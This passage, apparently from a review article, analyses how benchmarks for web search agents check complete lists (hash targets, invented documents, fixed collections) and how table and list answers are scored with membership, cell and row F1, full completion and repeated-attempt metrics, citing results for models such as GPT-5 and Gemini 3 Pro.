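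Wu and colleagues reason that seven sources of equal size make a Medium search seven times as large, so an agent that can check a fixed number of items is only a seventh as likely to succeed. But the lists in their sample task differ greatly in size. One has 100 items, while another has only one, Google's most popular code project. The answer, "1.19.5", comes from a list of the five most downloaded versions of NumPy, a programming library.

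A hash forces a search only if the answer is hard to guess, and this answer is easy to guess. A program could hash every version number from 0.0.0 to 50.50.50, about 130,000 candidates, in roughly a second and find the match without opening a web page. The question also has no date, so if another version overtakes 1.19.5, the hash will match an item that no longer belongs on the list.

### How much of the list an agent must check

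Suppose a list has N items in random order, and k of them are targets. The targets divide the other N − k items into k + 1 groups: those before the first target, those between each pair of neighbouring targets, and those after the last. Because the order is random, every group has the same average size, (N − k)/(k + 1). An agent that checks the items in order and stops at the last target skips only the final group. The average position of the last target is therefore

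N − (N − k)/(k + 1) = k(N + 1)/(k + 1)

An agent may instead run out of time after checking T items. The chance that these include the first target is T/N. If they do, the agent's other T − 1 checks cover T − 1 of the remaining N − 1 items, so the chance that they include the second target is (T − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. When there are few targets and many items, multiplying these chances gives approximately

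chance of finding all k targets ≈ (T/N)^k

The table applies the exact calculation to a list of 300 items.

| Targets | Average position of the last target | Chance of finding them all in 150 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 200.7 | 25% |
| 4 | 240.8 | 6% |
| 16 | 283.3 | 0.001% |

An agent that covers half the list passes half of the tasks with one target but almost none of those with 16.

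### Results from late 2025

Wu and colleagues tested nine models on the three harder levels, each as an agent that could search Google, open pages and run code. Each model made four attempts at every task, and an attempt succeeded only if the model found everything that matched the hash. Pass@4 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of the four attempts, and Avg@4 is the average success rate across the four attempts.

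| Model and level | Pass@4 | Avg@4 | Searches per attempt | Page visits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Medium | 47.5% | 27.5% | 7.8 | 101.8 |
| GPT-5, Hard | 32.7% | 25.5% | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5, Extra Hard | 20.0% | 20.0% | 9.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Medium | 30.0% | 18.8% | 84.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hard | 36.7% | 21.9% | 92.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Extra Hard | 6.7% | 3.3% | 125.8 | 9.3 |

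No other model's Pass@4 exceeded 17.9% at any level. GPT-5 mostly opened pages, while Gemini 3 Pro mostly issued searches, and neither approach was clearly better on the Hard tasks. GPT-5's two scores on Extra Hard are identical, so it solved the same tasks on every attempt.

The differences between the two models are uncertain because they seem to rest on few tasks. Wu and colleagues don't state the number of tasks, but the percentages fit about 40 at Medium, 49 at Hard and 30 at Extra Hard. If these counts are right, GPT-5 solved six of the Extra Hard tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved two, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

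Four of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, although Wu and colleagues write that every model's success fell at each level. They also report that agents made more tool calls on VERITAS than on WideSearch, with GPT-5 averaging 57 per attempt compared with 40. GPT-5's increase comes entirely from the Medium tasks, since it made about 24 calls on Hard and 37 on Extra Hard, both fewer than on WideSearch.

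A published record of one run is dated 29 December 2025. Nobody appears to have published VERITAS results for models released since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

### Whether a hidden item can stand in for the whole list

Wu and colleagues call finding a few hidden targets "computationally equivalent" to listing everything. They compare it to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck, which in the worst case means turning over all 52 cards. Both efforts grow in proportion to the size of the deck, but finding the ace takes an average of 26.5 cards, about half the 52 always needed to list the deck.

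Wu and colleagues tested the claim by giving Gemini 3 Pro tasks like those at the Easy level with up to 16 targets. They also found that it produced the full list 22.1% of the time. The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts if T/N is 0.43, the value that fits the result for one target.

| Targets | Observed success | Success predicted by (T/N)^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
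| 2 | 32.6% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 22.1% | Practically zero |

Wu and colleagues say that the results match the formula, but as the number of targets grew, success fell far more slowly than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that every run covers the same share of the list. They also offer a better explanation, that some runs cover the whole list and others fall well short. The runs that cover the whole list succeed no matter how many targets there are.

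The experiment supports the equivalence for 16 targets but not for one. With one target, the agent succeeded almost twice as often as it produced a full list, so about half of those successes probably came from incomplete lists. The success rate with one randomly chosen target estimates average recall, as it does with a randomly placed needle in a long text. The success rate with many targets is closer to the full completion rate, which is the share of tasks with nothing missing, wrong or added. The sample tasks for all four levels have one final target, so VERITAS scores are probably closer to measuring recall, at least where a task has a single list.

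A matching hash also confirms that the agent has the right answer and can stop, which never happens when someone asks for a complete list. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and let the agent run code only once per attempt. If it tries again, the system returns an error with an instruction to answer from the data it has. The agent must therefore decide when its list is long enough before it can check for a match, so the test still largely measures whether it can judge when to stop. Testers can't impose this rule on commercial research products, which is partly why Wu and colleagues left them out.

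Questions that state the number of targets give away more. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) notes a similar problem in document retrieval, where evaluators sometimes set the number of documents to review equal to the number of relevant ones. This makes topics easier to compare, but a real searcher would not know how many documents are relevant.

An index page can make the search much shorter. Wu and colleagues describe a successful run in which the agent opened one Hugging Face address that returned all of Google's models in a single list, then hashed them in one go. The program still checked every name, but the agent did very little searching. This shortcut works less well on the Hard tasks, because a list of KAF's songs doesn't usually include their lyrics.

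Some failures have little to do with coverage. A hash changes completely if the agent writes "guava" instead of "google/guava", or copies a lyric with different punctuation. In a failed run about Google's code projects, the agent's program, as printed, compares names with four hashes that differ from the four in the question, so even a complete list would have produced no match. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the agent's incomplete list, since it hashed only six names.

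### Inventing the documents

People who build a test can know every item on a list if they invent the facts themselves. *PhantomWiki* (2025) describes a program that creates fictional people with family ties, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes an encyclopedia-style article about each one. *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026) uses a similar world of 500 people, described in 5,864 one-sentence documents. Its questions include counts and lists of people who meet several conditions, and a program finds the answers by following the recorded relationships.

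*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) applies the method to business records. As in HoloBench, the answers come from database queries, but here a program invents the landlords, tenants, rents and dates and puts them into lease templates. The program also keeps facts consistent across documents, because many questions would be meaningless if each record named a different manager for the same department.

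The program can generate a new world for each test, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Ordinary questions lack this protection. *LiveBrowseComp* found that one model, given four attempts at each question, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp without any tools.

Invented documents lack much of what makes real searches difficult, such as contradictory sources, missing pages and doubtful cases. Roig accepts that success on them doesn't guarantee success on real documents, but argues that a system that fails on them will also fail on real ones. This seems likely but isn't certain, because real files often include registers or summaries that help a reader notice what is missing. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests how agents handle false sources, likewise treats its invented web as a complement to tests on the real one.

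A builder who knows all the facts can also test whether a system recognises that its answer is incomplete. Tallam's *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) has 72 business tasks with six documents each, and in most of them the system lacks permission to read an important document. Tallam knows the answers both with and without that document, so a program can check whether the system presents a partial answer as complete. GPT-4o presented a partial answer as complete in 4.8% of the tasks about company purchases that had a document withheld. Noticing the gap is much easier here than on the open web, because each task has only six documents and one of them states that restricted material exists. *SeekerGym* (2026) instead gives models partial collections, and its builders know how complete each one is.

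### Searching a fixed collection

A fixed collection keeps real documents but limits where the agent can look. People could in principle read every document and mark everything relevant. In practice, Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus by giving OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asking for web pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and adding to it. About a third of the original questions dropped out, and the rest average 6.1 evidence documents each.

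These labels let researchers separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% with the better search tool to 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the evidence, so most of its errors came from the search. *LiveBrowseComp* instead removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Six models answered an average of 26.1% of BrowseComp questions without tools, again with four attempts, but only 6.2% when they searched the reduced collection.

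The labels are incomplete, however. Checking all 100,195 documents against all 830 questions would take about 83 million judgments. Chen and colleagues collected the distracting documents through web searches and treated them as irrelevant. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) leaves these documents out of its own tests because they might help answer the question. That caution seems justified. In related tests of conversational search, *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined searches wrongly counted as misses under the labels. For one search method, the overlooked evidence in 41% of these cases was a document collected as a distractor for the same question.

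BrowseComp-Plus also asks for single answers, so finding all its evidence documents is not the same as listing every item in a set. The closest precedent for exhaustive tasks is the Total Recall track at TREC 2015, where systems had to get as close as possible to finding every relevant document while reviewing as few as they could. *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (2018) reports that the organisers had identified substantially all relevant documents beforehand for five of the track's seven collections. According to *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015), a server immediately told the system whether each document it submitted was relevant. Like a matching hash, this gave the system feedback most searchers would not get, though it imitated a real setting in which a lawyer or medical researcher reviews documents as they come in.

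*MetaSyn* (2026) asks agents to find the studies behind 422 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier research, in a collection of 140,585 articles. The meta-analyses report an average of 38.4 included studies each, but the builders could match an average of only 17.5 to articles by title. If an unmatched study is in the collection under a slightly different title, an agent that finds it may lose precision. Using a fixed collection doesn't make the answer key complete unless someone also labels every article in it.

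A small collection can make the search unrealistic. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent searches the BrowseComp-Plus files with ordinary command-line tools and no search index, which nobody can do with the whole web. Larger collections are more realistic but harder to label. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus with about 553 million documents, gathered independently of the questions. Its builders kept a question only if they could find evidence in the collection for every step of the reasoning. This ensures that each question is answerable, but not that they found all the evidence.

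| Method | What the builder can know for certain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hash on a real website | That the target is correct | A question that someone would want answered, and credit for partial lists |
| Invented documents | Every item, fact and total | The contradictions and gaps of real sources |
| Fixed collection of real documents | Everything relevant, but only if people judge every document | The size of the web and its constant change |

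If a fixed collection is too large to label, a benchmark builder could plant invented items among the real documents and measure the share an agent finds. This would give the exact recall for the planted items, but it would be a fair estimate of recall for the real items only if both were equally hard to find.

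## Scoring partial and complete answers

An agent's table can omit rows, include rows that don't belong and contain wrong values in the rest. Oolong gives partial credit for near misses only on single numbers, so benchmarks that ask for tables need a longer scoring procedure. The scoring programs for WideSearch and Ko-WideSearch read the answer as a table, match its rows to the gold rows, compare the cells in the matched rows and calculate the scores.

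Suppose a gold table has 40 rows and five columns, and the first column is the key. An agent returns 38 rows, 36 of which have keys in the gold table. Nine of those 36 rows have one wrong cell each. The answer's F1 score is 92.3% when computed over keys, 87.7% over cells and 69.2% over whole rows. If the entire table must match, the answer scores zero.

### Reading the table

WideSearch asks for answers as Markdown tables, which are plain text with vertical bars between columns. Wong and colleagues give an answer zero if a program can't read it as a table or if its column headings don't match those of the gold table. A judge model first pairs headings that mean the same thing, so an agent can write "Venue" where the gold table has "Host Venue".

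An agent can score zero at this step even if its search succeeded. Jeong's program accepts three table formats and gave no credit to some agents that found the answer but wrote it as prose or a numbered list. In tests by Lan and colleagues, agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro produced invalid tables, made faulty tool calls or left the task unfinished in 24% of cases. A strict format makes sense if another program will use the table, but a person could read the numbered list. Jeong also reports the parse rate, the share of answers that the program could read as a table, which helps separate formatting problems from search problems.

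### Matching the rows

The program next matches rows by their key columns, so a correct value in the wrong row earns no credit. In one WideSearch task, the agent must list the top five universities in each of five broad subjects. Wong and colleagues use the subject and the university together as the key, since one university can appear under several subjects. If an agent writes "MIT" and the gold table has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the judge model has to pair the two names before the program can match the rows.

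Failing to pair matching rows lowers the scores more than a wrong cell does. If the program failed to recognise the name in one perfect row of the 40-row example, it would count both a missing row and an extra one, and membership, cell and row F1 would each fall by 2.6 percentage points. A wrong value elsewhere in that row would lower row F1 by the same amount, but cell F1 by only 0.5 points, and would leave membership F1 unchanged.

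Jeong's program matches each returned row to at most one gold row. An agent that lists an airline twice gets credit for it once, and the duplicate lowers its precision.

### Comparing the cells

Exact text matching would reject many correct answers, such as "July 4th, 2024" when the answer key has "2024-07-04". Both benchmarks therefore assign a type of comparison to each column.

| Type of cell | WideSearch | Ko-WideSearch |
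|---|---|---|
| Number | Allows small differences in rounding or format | Allows a difference of up to 5% |
| Date | Accepts the same date in another format | Compares only as precisely as the vaguer date, so "2018" matches any day in 2018 |
| Web address | Compares addresses after standardising them | Compares the site and the page |
| Name or description | Requires an exact match or uses a judge model | Standardises the text and allows partial overlap |

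The judge model in WideSearch scores each cell 0 or 1 using a written criterion for the column. In the university task, an application deadline counts as right only if the month and day are correct. If the gold table lists several application fees, the agent has to give them all.

Fixed rules are easier to reproduce, but they can accept wrong answers. Jeong's 5% rule accepts 62 as an election winner's age when the gold value is 60, even though 62 is wrong. It rejects a fleet size of 11 aircraft when the gold value is 10. Jeong also does not score cells that have no true value, so an agent is not penalized for inventing one.

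### From counts to scores

Membership F1 depends only on the keys, while cell F1 covers every cell, including the keys. In the example, the 36 matched rows contain 180 cells, of which 171 are right. Row F1 counts a row only if all its cells are right, which is true of 27 of the 36 rows. *A-MapReduce* (2026), which describes an agent system for such tasks, defines row F1 as the overlap between two sets of rows, so row order doesn't matter.

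| Unit | Right | Returned | In the gold table | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row keys | 36 | 38 | 40 | 94.7% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| Cells | 171 | 190 | 200 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
| Whole rows | 27 | 38 | 40 | 71.1% | 67.5% | 69.2% |

The agent also fails the task under the full completion standard.

Cell F1 is at most membership F1, because a cell counts as right only in a matched row, and at least row F1, because every perfect row contributes all its cells. The gap between row F1 and the other two depends on how the errors are spread across rows. If the nine wrong cells were in three rows instead of nine, cell F1 would still be 87.7%, but row F1 would rise to 84.6%. If the agent got one column wrong in all 36 rows, cell F1 would be 73.8% and row F1 would be zero.

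A benchmark's overall F1 is usually the average of its tasks' F1 scores, so a 10-row table counts as much as a 533-row one. Readers therefore can't recalculate the overall F1 from the average precision and recall. In Wong and colleagues' results, a single agent using OpenAI's o3 had an average cell precision of 62.8% and an average recall of 49.8%. These would give an F1 of 55.5%, but the average F1 was 52.6%.

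### One name for different scores

An "item" is a cell in WideSearch but a row's key in Ko-WideSearch, so the two benchmarks' item scores aren't directly comparable. The answer in the example would have an item score of 87.7% under WideSearch's definition and 92.3% under Ko-WideSearch's.

"Column-F1" has the same problem. Jeong uses it for the share of non-key cells in the matched rows that are right. In the example, 135 of the 144 such cells are right, so the score is 93.8%. Missing rows don't affect it, so an agent that returned a single perfect row would score 100%. Lan and colleagues use the name for membership F1, and *Table-as-Search* also uses it to measure whether an agent found the right entities.

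| Score | WideSearch | Ko-WideSearch | DeepWideSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership F1 | Not reported | Item-F1 | Column-F1 |
| Cell F1 | Item-level F1 | Not reported | Item-level F1 |
| Row F1 | Row-level F1 | Row-F1 | Row-level F1 |
| Full completion rate | Success rate | Table success | Success rate |

### How table size affects the scores

The chance of a perfect table falls quickly with size, as the airline and concert tables showed. If an agent has 99% accuracy per cell and its errors are independent, it would get every cell right in 13% of 200-cell tables but in only about one in 23,000 tables with 1,000 cells.

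The full completion rate for a benchmark with tables of many sizes therefore depends mostly on the small ones. Suppose half the tables have 50 cells and half have 1,000. The same agent would complete about 61% of the small tables and none of the large ones. If it halved its error rate, it would complete 78% of the small tables but still less than 1% of the large ones. The overall score would improve, but someone who needed large tables would get almost no more complete answers than before.

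Row F1 doesn't depend on the number of rows in this way. This fits Jeong's results, in which row F1 was almost the same for tables of 8 to 15 rows (35.4%) as for those with more than 30 (35.0%). Row F1 does depend on the number of columns. With 95% of cells right and independent errors, 77% of five-column rows would be perfect, compared with 60% of ten-column rows. A comparison of row F1 between two benchmarks should therefore take the number of columns in their tables into account.

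### Why errors cluster

In Jeong's test, GPT-5.5 got an average of 74.3% of the non-key cells right within matched rows, and the average table has 64 such cells. If errors were independent, it would practically never have completed a table of that size, but it completed 19.3% of the tables. Some tables were much smaller or easier than average, but the gap is so large that the errors must also be concentrated in particular tables.

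One cause is a missing step in the agent's plan. In the university task, an agent searched for the top universities in each subject but never searched for their application deadlines or fees. One omission like this can spoil several columns. In another WideSearch task, the agent had to find economic growth rates for every country in sub-Saharan Africa. A broad query returned only figures for the whole region, and the agent gave up, losing the entire table.

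An agent can also repeat one misunderstanding throughout a column. In one of Jeong's examples, a task about the cast of a Korean dating show had a column for whether each person had children. The gold value was "yes", but GPT-5.5 wrote answers such as "3 children". It found the whole cast, but seven of the 12 rows counted as wrong because of mismatches in this column and in the addresses. In another task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all eight cities but left every population blank, so its row F1 was zero.

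Errors may also cluster because earlier mistakes in a model's output make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports this effect even when the model already has the plan and the facts it needs. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that, in experiments with Qwen3 models on dictionary lookups and running sums, the effect appeared at every model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Since most current agents reason this way, missed steps and repeated misunderstandings are probably more important causes of clustering in tables.

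### The case for full completion

Full completion is the closest measure of what users need when they rely on a list without checking it, such as when a company notifies buyers of a faulty product. For this reason, Jeong calls table success the truest metric.

An all-or-nothing score is much less useful for comparing systems, because most of them score close to zero. Suppose an agent has a true completion rate of 5% on WideSearch's 200 tasks. It would complete ten on average, but could complete anywhere from four to 16 by chance. An agent with twice that true rate might not score any higher. A table with 4,999 right facts out of 5,000 also gets the same score as an empty table, so the score gives developers little help in deciding what to improve.

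In Jeong's results, two models rank in opposite orders on full completion and row F1. Solar-Open-2-preview, a model from Jeong's own company, Upstage, completed 9.7% of the tables, while GPT-5.4-mini completed 5.7%. But Solar's row F1 was 24.4%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. Jeong attributes this to Solar getting a few short tables perfect and doing badly on the rest.

Formatting probably explains much of this. Solar returned a readable table for only 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 98.2% for GPT-5.4-mini. If unreadable answers count as zero, Solar's average row F1 on its readable tables was about 39%, higher than GPT-5.4-mini's 34%. The readable answers may have been for easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that Solar was the better searcher. The difference in full completion is only nine tables and may be partly due to chance. Still, a developer who saw only the row F1 might try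 to improve Solar's searching when its most common failure was formatting.

### The case for partial scores

Partial scores use far more of the information in each answer, so they separate systems that all have completion rates near zero. Jeong ranks the models by row F1, which ranged from 15.9% to 53.7% in Jeong's test. Row F1 credits only complete rows, although Jeong writes that it credits every correct cell. Cell F1 would show progress within incomplete rows.

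All these scores have the weakness of giving every item the same weight. The four missing rows in the example might be four minor entries or the four largest companies in a sector, and the scores would be identical. In the university task, a wrong application deadline lowers the score as much as a wrong home page, although only the wrong deadline could make an applicant miss a place. Gupta and colleagues also weight all answers equally and suggest distinguishing core from peripheral answers in future versions. Someone would then have to decide in advance which omissions matter, and users may disagree.

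F1 also penalizes a missing item and a wrong addition about equally, which obscures a difference that precision and recall show when reported separately. With a 40-item gold set, an agent that returns 36 right items and nothing else has an F1 of 94.7%, and one that returns all 40 plus four wrong ones has 95.2%. The longer list is much better for someone who can check and delete entries, but the shorter one is better for someone who will use every entry unchecked.

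### Lists padded with guesses

The answers in DeepSearchQA are sets rather than tables. Gupta and colleagues calculate precision, recall and F1 for each prompt and place each answer in one of four classes. The table shows how this scoring works for a request to list the eight planets of the solar system.

| Class | Definition | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Every right item and no wrong ones | All eight planets | 1.00 |
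| Correct with extraneous answers | Every right item and at least one wrong one | All eight and Pluto | 0.94 |
| Partially correct | Some right items but not all, with or without wrong ones | Seven planets | 0.93 |
| Fully incorrect | No right items | Only the Moon | 0 |

F1 gives nearly the same score to the list that includes Pluto and the one that lacks a planet, but the two lists fall into different classes. Gupta and colleagues describe a complete list with wrong additions as hedging, meaning that the agent includes doubtful answers to avoid missing a right one. Such an answer isn't fully correct, though its F1 stays fairly high if the set is large. For a prompt with a single answer, hedging counts as a failure, as it does in SimpleQA.

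Gupta and colleagues write that F1 strictly penalises agents that pad their lists with guesses. That is true of a long list of poor guesses, but a moderately likely guess can raise the expected score. Suppose an answer has c right items among n returned, and the gold set has g items, so its F1 is 2c/(n + g). Adding one more item with a probability p of being right gives an expected F1 of

2(c + p) / (n + g + 1)

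This is higher than the current F1 whenever p is more than half of that F1. In the example with 40 rows, membership F1 is 92.3%, so the agent would gain on average from adding any row that was more than 46% likely to belong. An agent with an F1 of 40% would gain on average from any guess that was more than 20% likely to be right. F1 therefore encourages weak agents to guess more freely than strong ones, while full completion penalises every wrong guess. Gupta and colleagues report the share of answers that are complete but padded, which helps reveal this behaviour.

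DeepSearchQA's overall F1 also needs careful interpretation because it averages two kinds of scores. About 35% of the prompts have a single answer, for which F1 can only be 0 or 1. The rest ask for lists, which can receive partial scores.

### Averaging attempts or taking the best one

An agent can give different answers to the same task, so researchers often run it several times on each one. Avg@N and Pass@N are like the Avg@4 and Pass@4 scores for VERITAS, but N can be any number of attempts. Avg@N can also be a mean of F1 scores. Max@N is the highest F1 score from the N attempts at each task, averaged across tasks.

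Suppose four attempts at the 40-row table have row F1 scores of 55%, 69%, 76% and 100%. Avg@4 for row F1 is 75%, and Max@4 is 100%. Avg@4 for full completion is 25%, since one attempt in four was perfect, but Pass@4 counts the task as solved. *Web2BigTable* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating agents, describes Avg@4 as measuring average reliability and Max@4 as measuring the best the system can do.

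A user who runs the agent once can expect the average score. To get the Pass@4 result, the user would have to run it four times and recognise the perfect table. The scoring program can do this because it has the gold table, which the user doesn't have. It is reasonable to assume that users can recognise a correct answer when answers are easy to check, as with solving an equation, but not when the answer is a list, which is slow to check for gaps.

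*LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of long searches for single answers, compares ways of choosing one answer from several attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of questions correctly in one attempt, and at least one of 16 attempts was right for 38.3%. Choosing the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence raised accuracy to 24.6%, about half of the possible improvement. This was the best of the three methods tested.

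Choosing among several attempts is harder when the answer is a list. A program can pick the single answer that most attempts agree on, but two long lists are seldom identical. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) treats such voting as inapplicable to tasks with several answers and instead gives eight attempts to another agent, which examines them and writes a combined answer. This beat a single attempt by an average of 13 to 18 points across six benchmarks, but by less on DeepSearchQA. A program could also count votes for each item separately, but it would then discard obscure items that only one attempt found.

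Gupta and colleagues report that the share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one sample to 85.7% with eight, but they don't explain how they selected or combined the samples. If one correct sample among the eight was enough, the higher figure is a Pass@8 score and not the accuracy a user would get.

Repeated attempts can also show whether failures are random. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each WideSearch task. In their main test, the same kind of agent had completed 1.1% of tasks per attempt. If every task had that chance of success each time, the agent would complete about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, but it completed fewer than 20%. The successes must have been concentrated on a small number of tasks, and repeated attempts rarely completed the others. The best cell F1 came close to 80%, so even the agent's best tables for most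 tasks contained errors or gaps.

### Errors in the scoring

A wrong decision by the scoring program has little effect on a partial score but can reverse an all-or-nothing one. Wong and colleagues had experts mark the cells in 200 answers from commercial systems, one for each WideSearch task, and then scored the same answers with four judge models. The models' agreement with the experts ranged from 97.8% to 98.3%, and was 98.0% for GPT-4.1, the default judge.

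A disagreement rate of 2% amounts to 20 cells in a 1,000-cell table. The following calculation is an inference that Wong and colleagues do not report. If an agent returned a perfect 1,000-cell table, and the program had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each cell, the table would almost never pass. For the table to have a 90% chance of passing, the program could wrongly reject no more than about one cell in 9,500.

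The real problem is probably much smaller. Many columns use exact rules that never involve the judge, and disagreements are more likely to be about doubtful cells than plainly right ones. In some disagreements, the program accepts a wrong cell instead of rejecting a right one. Disagreements probably also cluster in badly specified columns. But the 98% figure measures agreement on cells, so it can't show that full completion scores are accurate. A better check would have experts review whole tables that the program rejected because of only one or two cells.

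Jeong scores every system using the same comparator with fixed rules, which gives the same result every time and avoids variation between judge models. Jeong also used this comparator when building the gold tables.

Jeong gave rejected names, places and descriptions from nine systems to a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, to estimate how many correct answers the rules still rejected. The judge could accept a different wording of the same answer, such as "Gangwon Chuncheon" for "Chuncheon, Korea", but not a different place or person. This raised row F1 by 0.8 to 4.9 points. Stronger systems generally gained more, because a larger share of their apparent errors were differences in wording. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 45.0% to 49.9% and narrowly passed Gemini-3.1-Pro, which rose from 45.9% to 49.8%.

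The judge looked only at cells the rules had rejected, so the correction could only raise scores. It couldn't catch wrong answers the rules had accepted, such as an election winner's age that was wrong by no more than 5%. The results are good evidence that strict wording rules don't explain most of the missing rows. They don't show how accurate the original scores were overall, and Jeong keeps those scores for the main ranking.

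Differences in judge models, data versions and scoring methods can also make two published scores hard to compare. EvalScope, a software package that reproduces the scoring method of Wong and colleagues, lets users choose any judge model, and the choice can affect both row matching and cell comparison. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a tool for browsing the web, uses a newer judge than the original benchmark did. RLinf's *WideSeek-R1 Evaluation*, a guide to testing a search agent, uses a version of WideSearch with several data corrections. EvalScope also offers a simple text-matching option for the test by Gupta and colleagues, but warns that it isn't equivalent to the official judging.

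### Which scores to report together

Some recent papers, including *Web$hell* and *FALCA* (2026), report only cell F1 for WideSearch. *FALCA*, which presents a method for training search agents, also uses only the English half of the benchmark. This matters because in Wong and colleagues' test, o3 had a cell F1 of 60.0% on the English tasks and 45.2% on the Chinese ones.

Cell F1 alone can give nearly the same score to very different answers. The table compares the agent in the example with one that returned only 31 of the 40 rows but got every cell in those rows right.

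| Score | 38 rows, two extra and nine with an error | 31 perfect rows |
|---|---|---|
| Membership precision | 94.7% | 100% |
| Membership recall | 90.0% | 77.5% |
| Cell F1 | 87.7% | 87.3% |
| Row F1 | 69.2% | 87.3% |
| Full completion | Failed | Failed |

A useful report would include all five scores, the parse rate and the typical table size. It should give full completion separately for small and large tables. It should use Avg@N as the main result and label Pass@N and Max@N as the best of several attempts. *Web2BigTable* comes close. It reports cell F1, row F1 and full completion for both average and best attempts, but it doesn't include membership scores.

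Readers also need to know how much the results vary. Jeong ran three systems three times each on 30 tasks, and the standard deviation of row F1 was between 1.6 and 4.0 points. Jeong concludes that differences of more than about five points are reliable. This threshold accounts for variation between runs but not for the selection of tasks, which could also change the result. Readers need to know the judge model, the version of the gold data and the language of the tasks as well, because these could also affect the scores.

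Which answer in the table is better depends on the user. Someone who has to notify every customer would rather start with the 38 rows, since only four names are missing. Someone copying the figures straight into a spreadsheet would be better off with the 31 perfect rows.

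## What web agents score on complete collection

In August 2026, the best agents had a cell F1 above 80% on WideSearch but completed only about one table in five, according to *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (OpenRouter, 2026). A year earlier, no single agent had reached 58% or completed more than one table in 20. Agents have clearly improved, but the two results come from different set-ups, and developers seldom publish both cell F1 and the share of tables completed.

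### WideSearch in 2025

In the original test, Wong and colleagues gave each model Bing search and a tool for reading web pages, with only basic instructions. Each model attempted all 200 tasks four times. Among single agents, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average completion rate, 4.5%, or 36 perfect tables in 800 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, 0.4%, or about three tables. People working alone completed 20%. Cell F1 ranged from 41.3% for DeepSeek-R1 to 57.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, which completed half as many tables as o3.

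The agents did much less research than people. On average, o3 made 13 searches and opened about six pages per attempt, while people consulted about 44 pages per task.

Wong and colleagues also tested three companies' chat products, using the products' built-in browsing. They left out the companies' dedicated research products, which often returned long reports with several tables instead of the one table requested.

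| Model | Completed by the researchers' agent | Completed by the company's product | Cell F1 of the researchers' agent | Cell F1 of the company's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% | 4.3% | 51.0% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 52.6% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 57.9% | 48.4% |

Gemini had a higher cell F1 in Google's product than in the researchers' agent, while the other two models scored lower in their companies' products, with differences of 7 to 10 points. Developers call the tools, instructions and limits around a model its harness, and here the harness affected scores about as much as the choice among these three models.

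Wong and colleagues conclude from Kimi K2's results over up to 128 attempts per task that finding any one fact is fairly easy and getting every fact right in the same table is hard. That is plausible, but they scored only the best whole table for each task. Cells missing from that table may have appeared in other attempts, so the experiment can't distinguish facts the agent found only sometimes from facts it never found.

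The 2026 conference version of the paper reports a best completion rate of 7% instead of 5%. In the new abstract, Wong and colleagues describe the same 200 questions as before, but they don't name the system or explain the change. It could come from a newly added system, a rerun or corrected gold tables. The benchmark's website doesn't show which, because its top rate is the 5.1% from the 2025 paper, for a team of agents using o3. Some best-of-four scores differ between the website and that paper, however. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 has a Pass@4 of 5.0% in the paper and 9.0% on the website, although its average scores are identical.

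### DeepSearchQA in January 2026

Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, ran the DeepSearchQA tests for Gupta and colleagues. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Fully correct | Complete but padded | Nothing right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
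| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 40.2% |

The margin of error for the fully correct rates is about three points, so the top two systems are effectively tied. GPT-5 gave more fully correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro but had a lower F1, partly because it more often found no correct items.

The 66% here and the 4.5% on WideSearch aren't directly comparable, because a perfect score on DeepSearchQA usually requires far fewer correct items. About 35% of DeepSearchQA prompts have a single answer, and most answer sets are short. Suppose an agent has a 66% chance of returning a perfect list of three items, and its mistakes are independent. It would have about a 0.2% chance (0.66^15) of filling in a 45-cell table perfectly, and most WideSearch tables are far larger. The F1 scores aren't comparable either, because DeepSearchQA counts items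 in a list and WideSearch counts cells in a table.

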